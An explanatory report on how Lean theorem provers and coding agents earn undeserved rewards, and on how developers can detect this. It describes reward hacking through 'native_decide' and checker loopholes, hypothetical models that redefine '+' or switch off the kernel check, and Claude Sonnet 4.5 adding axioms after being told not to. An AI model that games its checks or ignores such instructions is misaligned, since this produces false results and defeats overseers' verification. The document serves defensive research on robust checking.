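*ProofGate*, presented at ICML in 2026, audited 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. It checked each prover's work with the version of Mathlib that the prover's developers had used. The tool inspects axioms, searches for banned tactics, tries to disprove the statements, rates how well they match the original problems, and combines the results into one score.

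None of the proofs used `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three and those for compiled evaluation. When only the standard three were allowed, all 438 DeepSeek proofs passed, but only 186 of Kimina's 197 did, because the other 11 used `native_decide`. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) had already reported 11 such proofs among Kimina's solutions, found by running SafeVerify, so two separately written tools gave the same count.

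DeepSeek's perfect result is less impressive because DeepSeek originally published 439 solutions and later removed the false one, presumably leaving the 438 that *ProofGate* checked. The audit also doesn't cover PutnamBench, where two of the three known false proofs appeared.

A clean audit therefore reveals little about what training rewarded. Developers publish only a small selection of proofs, which they can correct first, and most of the attempts that earned rewards stay private. A problem in the published proofs is more informative. If a harness accepted `native_decide` in Kimina's final results, it probably accepted the tactic during training too. Using the tactic doesn't mean the model cheated. In one of the 11 proofs, it was counting the elements of a small set, according to an explanation GasStationManager got from OpenAI's o3.

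*ProofGate* also estimated that 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items had a formal statement that didn't match the problem. This is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert labels, but two methods can produce similar rates and still flag different problems. The estimate comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are. Such a model could easily miss an error like the exponent `1 / 4` that Lean evaluates to 0.

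The auditors could not check the miniF2F proofs of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the released files contain the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of every proof.

Patel tested general-purpose coding agents on several Lean benchmarks and found a larger gap between compiling and passing:

| Model | Compiled without `sorry` | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
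| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

Most of the failures used `native_decide`. Some uses were trivial, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. But for one Putnam problem, which involves counting the pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} with a certain property, the model's whole proof was a single `native_decide` that tried all 1,048,576 pairs. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes added axioms after Patel told it not to.

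### The cost of strict checks during training

comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of an Erdős problem, with a prebuilt copy of Mathlib available. Böving considered this acceptable for a final verdict but guessed that training would need checks of about a second or less. Jannis Limperg explained that GPUs sit idle while the harness checks each batch of proofs, which wastes a lot of money.

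DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning produced 8,192 attempts per step. Checking all of them at 20 seconds each would take about 45 core-hours, or 43 minutes on 64 cores. But as Rute pointed out, only the proofs that compile need the slow check. If 5% of them compile, 64 cores can finish in about two minutes.

Much of the remaining work is repeated because comparator rechecks library theorems for every submission. Böving described a shortcut that treats each theorem from a trusted library as a permitted axiom, so the kernel can skip its proof. Böving didn't want to build this into comparator, because people should know exactly what it means when a proof passes. Niels Voss asked that any faster version at least have a different name.

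Rute thought developers still needed a fast tool. Without one, they would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end. For example, a model whose proofs passed the tactics but failed in the kernel might learn to turn off the kernel's check. Rute proposed using a fast check for rewards and a full replay every night or week and for all final results. Any disagreement between the two would reveal a loophole in the fast check.

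Axiom Math's *comparator* describes the tool as a slower and more thorough alternative to the company's ordinary proof check. For its benchmark results, the Seed-Prover team first looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and compared statements only at the end. This order is fine for a benchmark, but a training harness that gave rewards before comparing statements would reward a model for redefining `+`.

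### Checking a sample, or checking later

A harness can also run the strict check on a random fraction q of the rewarded proofs. If a loophole has earned n rewards, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1%, this reaches 95% when n is about 300. The earlier growth example had 4,096 attempts per step, η = 0.1, and a loophole that started in one of every 10,000 attempts. That loophole is rewarded for the 300th time after about 44 steps, when it appears in roughly 0.8% of attempts. A 1% sample would therefore probably detect the loophole before it became common, with a hundredth of the work of checking every rewarded proof.

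By then, though, training has reinforced the loophole about 300 times. Rechecking every rewarded proof a few steps later would take more computation but could catch the first use. Either way, the developers would have to remove the false proofs from any fine-tuning data and return to an earlier version of the model. They may have to go back far, since many of the Meituan prover's proofs still failed the new check after training had resumed with the repaired reward.

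### Old versions of Lean

Developers often train on an old version of Lean because the model has learned that version's library, so the checking tools have to support it too. SafeVerify has separate versions for DeepSeek's proofs (Lean 4.9.0), Seed-Prover's (4.14.0) and Kimina's (4.15.0). comparator needs a copy of lean4export that matches the project's version, and when Hanson first tried to set it up, it kept failing until he went back to an older release. Kim Morrison has since arranged for each new version of Lean to come with matching releases of comparator and lean4export, but this doesn't help a harness that stays on 4.9.0.

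A harness can keep building proofs with an old version of Lean and avoid that version's known kernel bugs by checking the proofs with a current external checker, if the checker can read the old export format.

### Should the checker's verdict be the reward?

In May 2025, shortly after Lean users had found DeepSeek's false proofs, GasStationManager questioned the usual practice of basing the reward directly on the checker's verdict. This works if the checker is perfect, but if it has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will reinforce the exploit. Nobody will be warned, because a successful exploit looks like a proved theorem. GasStationManager suggested assuming that every checker has bugs and designing the training to reveal them.

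Developers can put canaries, statements known to be false, among the training problems. If the harness accepts a proof of one, it has a loophole. Developers can also include both a statement and its negation without knowing which one is true.

Canaries are suited to catching loopholes that can prove any statement. Models tend to take shortcuts where honest attempts fail, and an honest attempt at a false theorem always fails. But Rute noted that a language model might not try to prove something obviously false, so the canaries have to look plausible. Canaries also won't reveal vacuous problems, because a vacuous theorem is provable and its negation isn't. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may be left with models that cheat only on other problems.

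The second idea was to have another language model read each accepted proof without access to Lean and judge whether it is valid. To encourage honest judgments, GasStationManager proposed proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it actually assigns. Computing the score requires knowing whether the proof was valid, and the harness's verdict may be wrong, so the reviewer would need training proofs whose validity someone had established separately.

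GasStationManager tried the idea on the false miniF2F proof with o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both noticed that `apply?` left a gap, but Zhu found that o3 had invented several errors and that Opus 4 had missed the whole-number division in the exponent. Both models then rejected a valid DeepSeek proof because they couldn't follow its chain of tactics. When GasStationManager asked them to check only the intermediate claims, they approved the outline of the false proof, although one of those claims is false as written in Lean. Such reviewers could flag proofs for a person to check, but their verdicts were too unreliable to decide rewards.

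### The next target

GasStationManager called the result a constant arms race, because each stricter checker becomes the next target for training to exploit. Meituan's syntax-tree check, for example, targets nine known patterns, so training against it would reward a model for finding another pattern that the check misses.

Rute replied that the race need not last long. If the reward depends only on a small, heavily inspected program that confirms the theorem exists and checks its statement and axioms, then a model has to find something like a real kernel bug to cheat. Developers can reduce that risk further by using independent checkers and a formally verified kernel, and by occasionally translating proofs into other systems such as Rocq or Metamath. GasStationManager agreed that trusting only the kernel and the standard axioms might be enough for now. But users who want to allow `native_decide`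 or prove facts about compiled programs have to trust much more code.

The kernel bugs of summer 2026 weaken Rute's reply, because the small program did have flaws. But a model that only writes proofs is far less likely to produce one of those exploits by accident than the line that redefines `+`, so even imperfect strict checks make a real difference for such models.

Developers can also keep one strict check out of training, so that the model gets no reward for fooling it. A growing gap between its results and those of the check used for the reward is then a clear warning that the model may be fooling the reward check. This works less well once developers use the strict check to choose between versions of the model, because they are then selecting for whatever passes it.

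As developers fix the software loopholes, badly translated problems will probably become the easiest remaining source of undeserved rewards. Rute expected many challenge files to contain mistakes. Böving warned that generating them automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI would be "an easy trap for correctness", since comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge is right.
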